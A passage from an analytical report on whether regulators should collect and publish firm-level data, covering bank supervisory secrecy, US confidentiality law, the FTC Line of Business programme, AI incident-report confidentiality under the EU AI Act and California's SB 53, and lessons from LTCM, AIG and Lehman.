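The evidence on emergency loans is weaker. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve lent to banks through its Term Auction Facility without naming the borrowers. It feared that banks would avoid borrowing if being named made them look weak. Peristiani and colleagues accept that anonymity may have been essential, but they point out that it did not help investors learn which banks were solvent. They did not test the effect of naming the borrowers.

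### Whether firms would tell regulators less

Bank supervisors often argue that publication would make banks less frank with them. In 1999 Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress that banks needed to know that supervisors would keep their information in the strictest confidence. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, developed this argument into an economic model, which Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain in plain terms:

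1. A supervisor cannot see everything that happens in a bank, so it depends partly on what the bank chooses to tell it.
2. A troubled bank that admits its problems has to deal with the supervisor's response.
3. If the supervisor publishes its findings, the bank also suffers the market's reaction.
4. Publication therefore gives the bank more reason to hide its problems, just when the supervisor most needs to know about them.

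Prescott concludes that publication makes examinations either less reliable or more expensive.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Let C be the cost to the bank of the supervisor's response and M the cost of the market's reaction, which is zero if the findings stay secret. If the bank hides a problem, the supervisor discovers it with probability q. The bank then pays a penalty F in addition to the other costs. Telling the truth is the cheaper choice if

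C + M ≤ q × (C + M + F)

or, after rearranging,

F ≥ ((1 − q)/q) × (C + M)

Suppose C is 10 and the supervisor discovers a quarter of hidden problems. A penalty of 30 is enough to make honesty worthwhile if the findings are secret, but the penalty has to be 90 if they are public and M is 20. A supervisor that could not raise the penalty above 30 would instead have to discover half of all hidden problems, which would probably take many more examiners.

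Prescott also argues that letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same effect as publishing them all. Suppose five banks have ratings from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. If none publishes, investors assume that each has the average rating of 3, so the banks rated 1 and 2 have an incentive to publish. The average of the other three is then 4, so the bank rated 3 publishes too, followed by the one rated 4. Investors can then infer the rating of the last bank. To keep ratings secret, a supervisor therefore has to forbid even good banks from revealing theirs, as American law does.

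*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that Prescott's model needs penalties for deception even when findings are secret, and that it leaves out any benefit from investors disciplining banks. Where such benefits exist, the post recommends publishing the findings and punishing untruthful banks more heavily.

Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, finds that secrecy has a cost of its own. In his model investors can see what the supervisor does, such as ordering a bank to raise capital, even if they cannot see why. An honest weak bank therefore suffers when the supervisor acts, so the supervisor has to reward honesty by sometimes letting weak banks off. Berlin assumes that the worst punishment for a lie is an order to raise the capital the bank should have had anyway. A weak bank will then tell the truth only if

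p_weak ≥ (1 − m) × p_strong

Here p_weak is the chance that a bank escapes the order after admitting weakness, p_strong is the chance that it escapes after claiming to be strong without being caught lying, and m is the chance that the supervisor's checks reveal the truth. If banks that claim to be strong always escape unless caught, and the checks reveal the truth three-quarters of the time, the supervisor has to let a quarter of the banks that admit weakness escape the order. If the checks reveal the truth only a tenth of the time, it has to let 90 percent escape. Those banks keep operating with too little capital, and investors charge all banks more because they know this. Berlin concludes that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the supervisor's model is inaccurate.

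Very large penalties would strengthen the case for secrecy in Berlin's model, because the supervisor could then obtain the truth without offering leniency. The blog post is consistent with this, because it includes benefits from market discipline that Berlin leaves out. Banks also supply much of the data for stress tests, whose results are public, so publication doesn't stop them from reporting altogether. The price studies cannot show whether publication makes banks report less frankly.

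### Regulators' own interests

Regulators may also prefer not to have firm-level data. Flood and colleagues mention a government audit that identified legal liability as an obstacle to sharing data between agencies, since a leak might expose a firm's sensitive information, people's personal details or unproven complaints. A regulator that receives a warning and ignores it can expect blame if the firm later fails. An agency with more reports than its staff can read may rely on industry experts to interpret them, which could bring it closer to the industry's point of view. A regulator that publishes a good rating may seem to vouch for the firm.

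The last concern is mainly about publication, but the others arise as soon as the regulator receives the data, so they are reasons to collect less as well as to publish less.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. Lawmakers can limit an agency's liability, and a higher reporting threshold reduces the number of reports. Regulators' fear of blame is a poor reason to avoid collecting data, because that fear may be what makes them act. *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*, a commentary by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics on official reviews of bank failures, criticises supervisors for missing or disregarding many obvious warnings. The reviewers could establish this because they had the examination reports.

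### Security

A detailed register of an industry's sites, equipment and suppliers could help a thief, a saboteur or a hostile government. Each firm already holds its own part of this information, but a register collects it in one place, so a single break-in could expose the whole industry. This argument applies to confidential reports as well as published ones, because confidential reports can be stolen.

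The risk depends on how much detail the register contains. A saboteur could learn very little from a company's total electricity use, but a great deal from the address of each site and the layout of its power supply. A regulator can therefore collect one figure per company and inspect the detailed records at the company's premises, or require firms to produce them on request. The regulator would then be slower to respond in an emergency and would have to trust firms to keep accurate records. But the security argument is not a reason to do without firm-level figures altogether.

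Collecting only totals would not necessarily remove the risk either, because a trade association or auditor that added up the firms' figures would also become a target.

### The case for publishing more

Supporters of publication argue that investors can restrain a firm before its regulator does. Investors who see that a bank is taking large risks will charge it more to borrow or refuse to lend, and managers who expect this will take fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra give the example of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. These lenders paid rising interest on deposits while earning fixed rates on old mortgages, but their accounts showed the mortgages at their original value. Reporting market values would have revealed the losses much earlier, when they would have cost taxpayers less.

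Flood and colleagues speculate that, before the 2008 crisis, even a published daily total for contracts insuring against default might have led investors to deflate the bubble in mortgage securities sooner.

Pressure from investors can also lead managers to make worse decisions. Suppose a bank can choose between a project that earns 6 this year and 3 next year, and one that earns 3 and then 8. If investors see this year's earnings but not which project produced them, managers who care about the current share price may choose the first, although the second earns more overall. Goldstein and Sapra worry that publishing stress test results could similarly lead banks to take short-sighted measures to pass. They still favour publishing the results, mainly because it benefits the financial system as a whole.

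Publication also exposes the regulator to scrutiny. Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of the 2009 test's success to supervisors announcing beforehand what a bank needed in order to pass and what would happen if it failed. Outsiders could then check whether the supervisors did what they had said. Many observers found Europe's first tests, in 2010, much less credible.

Without publication, outsiders may not know that supervisors have found serious problems. In June 2023, 18 large American banks had 221 unresolved supervisory findings, up from 157 a year earlier, according to Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024). About half lacked a satisfactory rating. Investors were not allowed to know which banks had which problems, although securities law normally requires companies to disclose information this important. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation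 and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, if they had known more about its position earlier. They might also have started the run earlier, and nobody can tell whether that would have been better.

Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, an essay by a historian of bank supervision, makes a broader case against this secrecy. It argues that the rules protect communication between banks and supervisors but do almost nothing for public accountability. Examiners may choose not to tell customers that their bank is cheating them. A well-run bank cannot use a good rating to win investors' trust. Researchers have failed to obtain some records more than a century old, and officials have deliberately destroyed others.

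The essay describes these harms without measuring them, but some of its proposals would also weaken the argument about candour. Its most radical proposal is to abolish the special protection, and a more moderate one is to publish final ratings or edited examination reports. The mildest is to preserve all records and release them after a delay, preferably of years rather than decades. A delay would reduce M in the calculation above, because the market reacts less to old problems than to current ones. Delayed release would do little for investors, but historians and legislators could still judge whether supervisors had done their job.

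Others have suggested publishing only part of the information. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed that large banks disclose important examination findings along with their own explanations. Federal Financial Analytics suggested publishing each bank's overall CAMELS rating while keeping the examination report confidential.

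The Dutch and German governments both rescued banks in 2008, on roughly the same scale relative to their economies. Afterwards the Dutch authorities released more data on individual banks, while the German authorities kept their strict confidentiality rules. Deposit insurance seems to be a key reason for the difference. The Netherlands switched from a scheme that collected money from banks after a failure to one that collected it in advance, with the government as the final guarantor, which led to questions about individual banks' accounts. The German scheme favoured continued secrecy. The comparison helps to explain why governments disclose, but it doesn't show which policy made banks safer.

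### Which objections apply to confidential reports

Competitive harm, runs and the loss of insurance occur only if rivals, depositors or other banks learn the information, so apart from the risk of leaks, they are not reasons to withhold firm-level data from a regulator. Concerns about security, workload and legal liability also apply to confidential reports, but they are mostly reasons to collect less detail or to protect it better.

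The argument about candour is harder to classify as for or against disclosure, because publication makes firms less candid with regulators but secrecy does not fully solve the problem. With M at zero in the calculation above, a bank still bears C, the cost of the supervisor's response, so a firm has some reason to mislead any regulator that can fine it or restrict its business. It may also doubt that its report will stay secret. *Transparency and Confidentiality in the Post Financial Crisis World*, an article from the law firm Davis Polk, warns that information requests, subpoenas or Congress could force disclosure and make financial firms reluctant to volunteer data.

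Totals would only partly solve this problem. A firm has less to fear from reporting truthfully if the regulator cannot trace its figure, so C falls. But the regulator is also much less likely to detect a false report, so q falls too. This matters if the firm has another reason to lie, such as keeping an industry total below the level that would trigger new rules. If q falls to zero, no penalty can deter a false report.

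## The laws that keep reports confidential

A firm that reports to a government in confidence may worry that the agency will publish its figures, pass them to another agency or use them in a case against it. American law protects firms against these to different degrees, under three main models:

- Statistical confidentiality rules out all three. The agency may use the figures only to produce statistics.
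- Supervisory confidentiality covers banks' reports and examinations. It forbids publication and restricts sharing, but a supervisor can act against a bank because of what it reads.
- Trade-secret protection keeps a firm's commercial information from the public, and so from its rivals. It generally leaves the agency free to use the information, and often to share it with other authorities.

### Information given for statistics

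Title 13 of the United States Code governs the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses as well as counting people. The Bureau's officials may not use a return for anything except statistics, let anyone but sworn staff examine it, or publish anything that identifies the respondent. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, applies a similar rule to other federal agencies that collect data under a promise to use them only for statistics. It specifically rules out regulatory and law-enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent. An official who wilfully discloses the data can go to prison for up to five years.

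These promises remove most of a firm's reasons to lie. In the earlier calculation about a bank that hides a problem, the cost of the supervisor's response (C) and the cost of the market's reaction (M) would both be zero. But the promises also leave a regulator with nothing to act on. Suppose again that Firm A holds 60 units, four other firms hold 10 each, and the law allows each firm at most 50. The statistical office's staff can see that Firm A is over the limit, but they may not tell the agency that enforces it, which receives only the total of 100.

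In 1956 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began investigating acquisitions by a paper company. It later demanded the company's own file copies of its census returns. The census form carried a notice that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the demand in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The judges reasoned that the law bound only the officials who received the returns, and that a notice on a form could not extend the law to copies in the company's files. The government's own lawyer had argued that the copies should be protected from disclosure, because firms would otherwise be less open with the Census Bureau.

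Congress protected the file copies the following year, but not the facts in them. *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, recounts how a House committee rejected wording that would have covered census "information, reports and other data". A regulator can therefore ask a firm the same question as the Census Bureau, but it cannot require the same answer. This matters because junior staff often fill in census forms using estimates and without legal review, and the firm can correct those figures before it certifies them to a regulator.

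The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) shows how strongly the law protects returns held by the Census Bureau itself. After the 1980 census found that Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, had lost population, both claimed that the Bureau had counted occupied homes as vacant and asked for its address lists to check. A judge in Denver had ordered the Bureau to give the list, with the names removed, to city employees who had sworn to keep it secret. The Supreme Court unanimously refused both requests. It held that the law protects the raw data as well as people's identities, even when local governments want the data only to improve the statistics. The case was about households, but the same section of Title 13 protects businesses.

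A regulator with its own power to demand reports can ask each firm the survey's questions again, though this requires a second form and causes some delay. A regulator without that power can see only the survey's totals.

### Bank reports and trade secrets

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, such as census returns. Exemption 8 covers bank condition, operating and examination reports that a supervisor uses. An agency can withhold such a report without showing that releasing it would harm the bank.

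The FFIEC's *Country Exposure Report*, the form on which American banks report their foreign lending, is an example. A notice on its first page states that the three federal bank regulators consider each bank's figures covered by exemption 8 and will not disclose them voluntarily. The word "voluntarily" leaves room for a court order. The notice makes no promise about how the regulators will use the figures, which they collect to judge whether a bank has lent too much in one country. An executive of the bank must certify that the figures are true. In the earlier calculation, the notice reduces M but leaves C unchanged.

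Most industries have no exemption of their own, so they depend on exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades most courts applied a test from 1974 to information that firms had to submit. The government could usually withhold that information only if releasing it would make such information harder to obtain in the future or would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm.

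The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps every year. The department refused, and a trial court ordered it to release the figures because disclosure would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The three justices who dissented on this point would still have required some genuine harm.

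The ruling makes firm-level figures easier to withhold. Before it, a firm might have needed economic evidence of how rivals would use a figure. Now the firm can show that it normally keeps the figure private and that the agency promised to do the same. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without such a promise, so firms have good reason to ask for one before they report.

These exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not forbid it to release one. Other laws do, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

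### The Line of Business programme

The FTC tested the limits of these protections in the 1970s, when its Line of Business programme demanded detailed accounts from hundreds of large companies. Many companies had been buying businesses in unrelated industries, and their combined accounts no longer showed what each business earned. *FTC Bureau of Economics History* describes this loss of information as a major reason for the programme. It also mentions an older hope at the agency that businesses would enter the most profitable industries if they could see which ones those were, and that the added competition would reduce the need for antitrust cases.

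The FTC began designing the survey in 1970 and sent a first version to 345 companies for the 1973 reporting year. In August 1975 it ordered 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to file reports for 1974. Each company had to divide its business among about 260 standard categories, report its revenues, costs, profits and assets for each, and reconcile the results with its published accounts. The FTC planned to add up the figures in each category, look for industries with unusually high or low profits, and use the results to choose which industries to investigate. Its own rules allowed it to use the individual reports only to compile statistics from which no company could be identified.

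The FTC rejected 180 requests from firms to withdraw the orders, and by early 1976 more than 150 companies had sued, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Annual Line of Business Report 1977* (1985). A related survey asked more than 1,100 companies for the value of the products they had shipped in 1972, and 390 of them asked the FTC to withdraw it. Some argued that the survey broke the Census Bureau's promise of confidentiality because it repeated a question from a census form. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the companies remained free to give the FTC a different answer.

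The companies also argued that the FTC should have followed the procedure for making a formal rule. The judges replied that a demand for reports is a kind of investigation, which does not require that procedure. The trial court had invited five companies to submit estimates of the cost of reporting and found that even the highest were negligible compared with the companies' operating budgets.

Another objection was that rivals could work backwards from published totals to a single company's figures. The judges considered this premature, because the FTC had not yet published anything and its rules required it to prevent such disclosure. A company could also attach a request explaining why its figures were especially easy to identify. More importantly, the judges agreed with the trial court that even a valid confidentiality claim would not excuse a company from reporting, though the risk of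 disclosure could limit what the FTC published.

Eight oil companies and General Mills, a food company, were already defending themselves in FTC cases and feared that the agency's prosecutors would read their reports. In June 1978 the FTC had concluded that its rules of procedure did not stop prosecutors from seeing information the agency had properly obtained for another purpose. The appeals court upheld the orders to report and told the companies to raise their concern in the cases against them. The promise to use the reports only for statistics still depended on the FTC's own regulations, which a later Commission could have changed.

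In May 1980, the U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (1980) put the promise of confidentiality into law. Only designated sworn staff could examine a company's Line of Business report, and they could use the data only for statistics. They could not disclose identifiable data to the public or to any other federal agency. The FTC had to obtain information for a case through its ordinary investigative procedures. The Act let the FTC share most other confidential business information with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that promised to keep it confidential.

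Under the law, the FTC could see from its totals that an industry was unusually profitable. But to find out which companies were responsible, it would have had to demand figures from them that its statisticians already held.

All 437 companies covered by the 1974 survey had filed their reports by December 1978, but the FTC did not publish the totals until September 1981. It published the totals for 1977, the last year of the survey, in April 1985. Staff checked whether each total could reveal an individual company's figures and combined or omitted categories where necessary. Companies had reported in 275 categories for 1977, and the FTC could publish 251 categories or combinations. It had also held back several textile totals from earlier years until it settled complaints by two companies in 1984.

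The published figures allowed comparisons between industries. In 1977, for example, breakfast cereals were among the four most profitable categories, measured by operating income as a share of assets. But the figures for that year were eight years old when they were published.

By then the programme had ended. In 1979, when the GAO, Congress's audit office, approved the form for the fourth time, it asked the FTC to weigh the benefits against the costs. The FTC began a study in 1981 and stopped collecting data while it decided. In April 1984 it concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits, and it did not resume collection. The delays and the ban on using the data for enforcement had probably reduced the benefits, since the programme's original purpose was to help the agency choose its investigations.

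The programme was more useful to researchers, who could use about 4,000 observations a year, each showing one company's results in one industry. Earlier studies had found higher profits in industries with few firms, which many economists took as a sign of collusion. *FTC Bureau of Economics History* (2018) reports that the relationship no longer looked robust with the new data, and that any that remained seemed to come from something else, such as the efficiency of large firms. It notes that a former head of the bureau might dispute this interpretation. Outside scholars could take part only if the FTC appointed them as special employees, and the FTC had to approve their results before publication.

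### The clauses that cover AI reports

The confidentiality provisions for AI reports are closer to the rules for banks than to those for the census. The table compares three of these provisions with Title 13, the census law.

| Law | Who may see a report | With whom they may share it | May they use it in enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census law (Title 13) | Sworn census staff | Nobody, if the respondent is identifiable | No |
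| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | The President and the officials who exercise this power for him | No list of recipients; disclosing confidential information requires a presidential finding | Yes, at least to enforce the Act itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act | One another, and foreign regulators with suitable confidentiality agreements | Yes |
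| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and its Attorney General | For incident reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Yes; no clause forbids it |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the President powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it for his 2023 order on reporting large training runs. That order has been revoked, but a later president could use the Act to demand such reports without a new AI law, though Congress must periodically renew most of the Act, including section 705.

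Section 705 makes a report confidential if the firm requests it or the President considers the report confidential. Officials may disclose it only if the President determines that keeping it secret would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The section leaves unclear whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure. It also does not restrict the information to statistical use, so a developer could not expect its report to be treated like a census return.

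Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and source code. It also protects inspections, investigations and legal proceedings from harmful disclosure, so authorities may keep a report secret partly to use it in a case. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. Deletion reduces what a hacker could steal, but could also prevent a regulator from checking old reports when a new problem appears.

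SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, exempts developers' reports from the state's public-records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's page about the law, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence. Developers use it to report critical safety incidents, and the largest ones also send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law treats these summaries differently from incident reports, requiring Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that permits transfers to other authorities does not mention them.

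Before transferring an incident report, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require the developer's consent. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise those interests.

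California's exemption applies only to the state's own public-records law. If the state sent an incident report to a federal agency, anyone could request the federal copy under FOIA, and the agency would need a federal exemption to refuse. *Argus Leader* would help a developer that had kept the details private, but it is less clear whether California's promise of confidentiality would count as the government's assurance of privacy.

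## Banking and derivatives: from market totals to firm exposures

In 1977 American bank supervisors started the Country Exposure Lending Survey. Each large bank told the supervisors in confidence how much it had lent in each foreign country, and the supervisors published only the totals. In the 1990s central banks began to publish similar totals for derivatives. The response to the crisis of 2007–09 fits fairly well with the common view that financial crises push regulators from market totals towards data on individual firms, but earlier crises had different results.

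### Country lending and the debt crisis of 1982

The Federal Reserve's *Country Exposure Lending Survey* (1978) reported that 124 American banking organisations had combined claims of $12.4 billion on Brazil and $10.8 billion on Mexico in June 1978. It also divided each country's debt by type of borrower and by when the loans fell due. Mexican borrowers had to repay about 46 percent of their debt within a year.

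The survey was also meant to show who would ultimately have to pay. If the London branch of a French bank borrowed money, the loan appeared in one table as a claim on Britain and in another as a claim on France, because the head office was responsible for the branch's debts. Such adjustments cut the banks' claims on Britain from $34 billion to $19 billion, and those on offshore banking centres from $25 billion to $6 billion.

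But the tables did not name any banks, so investors could not tell from them which banks had lent too much. The average bank in the survey had $87 million in claims on Mexico. Losing that amount would be a minor problem for a bank with $2 billion of capital, but it would wipe out the capital of a bank with $80 million. The figures were also more than five months old when the supervisors released them.

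The totals showed little sign of danger. Foreign claims grew by 12 percent in 1978 and by 13 percent in 1979, when they reached $246 billion. The *Country Exposure Lending Survey* (1980), from the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board, described the latest increase as moderate. In late 1982 several Latin American countries had severe difficulty repaying their debts.

The supervisors had each bank's figures throughout this period, so a lack of firm-level reports cannot explain why banks entered the crisis with such large exposures. GAO's *International Banking* (1986) reports instead that before 1979 the three federal bank supervisors had no common way to judge the risk of lending to a country, and their examiners could treat loans to the same country differently. In 1979 they set up a joint committee, which eventually met about three times a year and voted on how risky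 each country was.

After the crisis, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. It required supervisors to examine banks for country risk, which they had previously done on their own initiative. It also required banks to set money aside against loans to countries that had stopped servicing their debts and had no definite prospect of recovery. Under the supervisors' rules, a bank with $100 million in such loans would usually have to set aside $10 million at first and might have to add $15 million each year after that.

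The Act also required banks to file their reports every quarter instead of twice a year, and within 45 days instead of 60. *12 USC 3906* requires banks to publicly disclose foreign exposures that are large relative to their assets or capital. Three weeks after the Act became law, the FFIEC (1983) proposed a public supplement to the confidential report. The supplement became form FFIEC 009a, which banks began to file in 1984.

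In the supplement, a bank names each country where its exposure exceeds 1 percent of its assets or 20 percent of its capital, and gives the amount for each. If its exposure to a country is smaller but exceeds 0.75 percent of assets or 15 percent of capital, the bank names the country but gives only a combined amount for all such countries.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in assets, $500 million in capital and these exposures:

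| Country | Exposure | Share of assets | Share of capital | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $110 million | 1.1% | 22% | The country and the amount |
| Brazil | $90 million | 0.9% | 18% | The country, and $170 million for Brazil and Chile together |
| Chile | $80 million | 0.8% | 16% | The country, and $170 million for Brazil and Chile together |
| Peru | $50 million | 0.5% | 10% | Nothing |

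Supervisors would see all four amounts in the confidential report. The Act therefore gave them more frequent data of a kind they already had, while investors could see for the first time which banks had very large exposures. In August 2025 the supervisors moved to extend both forms through 2028 without changes, according to PRIA's *Bank Exposure Reports Extended* (2025).

### The first derivatives totals

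Derivatives markets grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of the payments banks owed under these contracts did not appear on their balance sheets. As *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* explains, bank supervisors and statistical agencies therefore saw little of them. In 1992 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a forum of rich countries, called for better statistics.

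In April 1995, central banks in 26 countries surveyed dealers about their derivatives positions and found contracts with a notional amount of about $41 trillion, more than earlier studies had led them to expect. Adjusting for missing reports raised the estimate to $47.5 trillion.

The survey's organisers wanted more frequent figures from a smaller group of large dealers. Under a plan in the BIS's *Proposals for Improving Global Derivatives Market Statistics* (1996), each dealer would report its positions to authorities in its home country, which would add up the dealers' figures, and the BIS would combine the national totals. If a country had three dealers with positions of 50, 30 and 20, its central bank would see all three figures, but the BIS would receive only the total of 100.

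Two international committees, one of bank supervisors and one of securities regulators, had already published a common minimum list in May 1995 of the information that supervisors should have about each firm's derivatives. The plan for regular market totals built on that list, and the new statistics were mostly more detailed versions of its items.

The Group of Ten's central bank governors approved the regular collection of derivatives statistics in January 1997, according to the BIS's *G-10 approve regular collection of derivatives market statistics* (1997). They asked for notional amounts, gross market values and dealers' total credit exposure before and after netting, which sets off what two firms owe each other. Dealers divide their positions by contract type, currency, time to maturity and counterparty type, so the figures separate business with financial institutions from business with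 other customers without naming either.

The first results were for the end of June 1998 and covered 75 firms with nearly 90 percent of the market. *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998*, published by the BIS, put the notional amount at $70 trillion, the gross market value at $2.4 trillion and the dealers' credit exposure after netting at $1.2 trillion. The notional amount was 47 percent higher than in the 1995 survey, but the BIS estimated the increase at about 130 percent after adjusting for exchange rates and a change in reporting method.

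The semi-annual figures now come from dealers based in 12 countries and territories. Every three years the BIS runs a larger survey of trading, which covers more than 1,100 dealers in over 50 countries and territories. Since 2004 it has published measures, going back to June 1998, of how concentrated some of the markets are. These show whether a few dealers dominate a market, but they do not identify a customer that has traded too much with several dealers.

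### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a customer of this kind, nearly failed before the first totals appeared. It was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people, and it borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between similar securities. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, LTCM lost money so quickly that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called its main creditors together. In September, 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to keep it from collapsing.

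The BIS published its totals for June on 23 December, three months after the rescue. Earlier publication would probably not have helped. LTCM had swaps with a notional amount of more than $750 billion, very large for a single fund but only about 1 percent of the $70 trillion market. The totals did not show that one fund was the counterparty to so many of the dealers' contracts. Each dealer knew about its own trades with LTCM but not the fund's trades with other dealers.

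American regulators lacked some of the firm-level data as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC had limited authority over companies affiliated with the securities and futures firms they regulated. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that these limits made it harder for them to identify the kind of risk LTCM posed.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together four American financial authorities, reviewed the case in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) and identified excessive borrowing as the main problem. The group recommended that hedge funds and public companies disclose more about their risks every quarter, and that Congress let the SEC and the CFTC obtain information from the unregulated affiliates. It did not propose extensive regulation of the funds themselves. According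 to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*, Marge Roukema, who chaired a House subcommittee on banking, doubted that quarterly disclosure would be enough. LTCM's condition had changed from sound to desperate in less than two months, so a quarterly report could easily have failed to show the danger.

The disclosure plan had little effect. The House considered a bill on hedge fund disclosure, but it did not become law. In 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring hedge fund managers to register with it, but a federal appeals court overturned the rule two years later. When the next crisis began in 2007, neither American regulators nor the public had regular, comprehensive reports on hedge funds.

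### What the totals showed in 2007–09

Before the crisis, many European banks bought long-term dollar assets, such as American mortgage securities, although they took many of their deposits in other currencies. They obtained some of the dollars through foreign exchange swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later at a fixed rate. The swaps usually expired long before the securities matured, so the banks had to keep renewing the swaps. In the crisis, lenders of dollars became nervous, and central banks had to supply dollars.

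The BIS derivatives totals could not show this need for dollars. If a German bank receives $10 billion in a swap and an American bank provides it, both banks have a $10 billion position. The statistics record the size of each position but not which side the bank is on.

Cecchetti, Fender and McGuire (2010), in *Toward a global risk map*, estimated the missing information from a different set of totals. The BIS banking statistics cover about 7,000 banking entities from some 40 countries, and they divide each national banking system's assets and liabilities by currency. The estimate had three steps:

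1. For each country's banks, subtract dollar liabilities from dollar assets.
2. Assume that banks avoid exchange-rate risk. Banks with more dollar assets than dollar liabilities must then have obtained the difference through swaps.
3. Add the dollars that the banks had borrowed, on balance, from other banks and from central banks. Like the swaps, most of this money was probably short-term.

Canadian, Dutch, German, Japanese, Swiss and British banks all had more dollar assets than dollar liabilities. Together they appeared to need about $1.2 trillion from swaps. Banks from other countries could supply roughly $800 billion of this, so the remaining $400 billion must have come from outside the banking system.

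Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that the first group's funding gap, the long-term dollar investments the banks financed with short-term dollars, reached well over $1 trillion in mid-2007. This was a minimum because it assumed that everything the banks owed to non-bank customers was long-term. If all of it was short-term, the gap could have been as large as $6.5 trillion.

The totals contained evidence of a serious problem and showed the banks' nationality and the currency they needed. But they left the size of the problem very uncertain and did not identify the weak banks. The estimate also came after the event. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that authorities had not made good use of some of the data they already had. An analyst would have combined the figures in this way only if they already suspected a shortage of dollars.

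In the same paper, Cecchetti and colleagues had less success estimating the size of the yen carry trade, in which an investor in effect borrows yen at a low interest rate and invests in a currency that pays more. If many investors end such trades at once, exchange rates can jump. Speculators use swaps for this, so their positions don't show up on balance sheets. The economists estimated how many yen Japanese banks had supplied through swaps (more than $1 trillion worth in some years), subtracted the amount that ordinary investors in yen assets seemed to need, and treated the remainder as speculation. The remainder grew after 2005, as did speculators' positions in the CFTC's futures data, but the two measures later diverged. The economists could not say whether their estimate was reliable.

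### What the totals missed: AIG and Lehman Brothers

By the end of 2007, the American insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out if a borrower defaults, on about half a trillion dollars of debt. The BIS put the whole market at about $58 trillion, so AIG accounted for less than 1 percent of it. But most large dealers both bought and sold this protection, while AIG had mainly sold it and had not hedged. When the mortgage securities it had insured lost value, its customers demanded collateral it could not provide, and the American government rescued it in September 2008.

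The notional total counts protection sold and protection bought in the same way, so it showed neither the size nor the direction of AIG's position. A firm that has both sold and bought protection on the same $500 billion of debt may have little risk, but AIG had a great deal.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, blamed AIG's failure mainly on these sales. In its 2011 report, it found that AIG had neither put up initial collateral nor set aside capital to cover them. It also concluded that leading officials did not clearly understand the financial system they oversaw, largely because important markets were opaque.

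The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in the same week, had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Officials could not work out from a figure for the whole market which other firms would lose money if Lehman defaulted, or how much. They needed Lehman's position with each counterparty, after netting and collateral.

Better reports would not necessarily have saved AIG. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised its parent company and could examine it, and AIG's own staff had records of its credit default swaps. Yet the agency's former director told the inquiry that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on them.

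### Contract and fund data after the crisis

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, which are databases of individual contracts. Because each entry identifies the parties, a regulator can look up one firm and add up its contracts with every dealer, which nobody had been able to do for LTCM.

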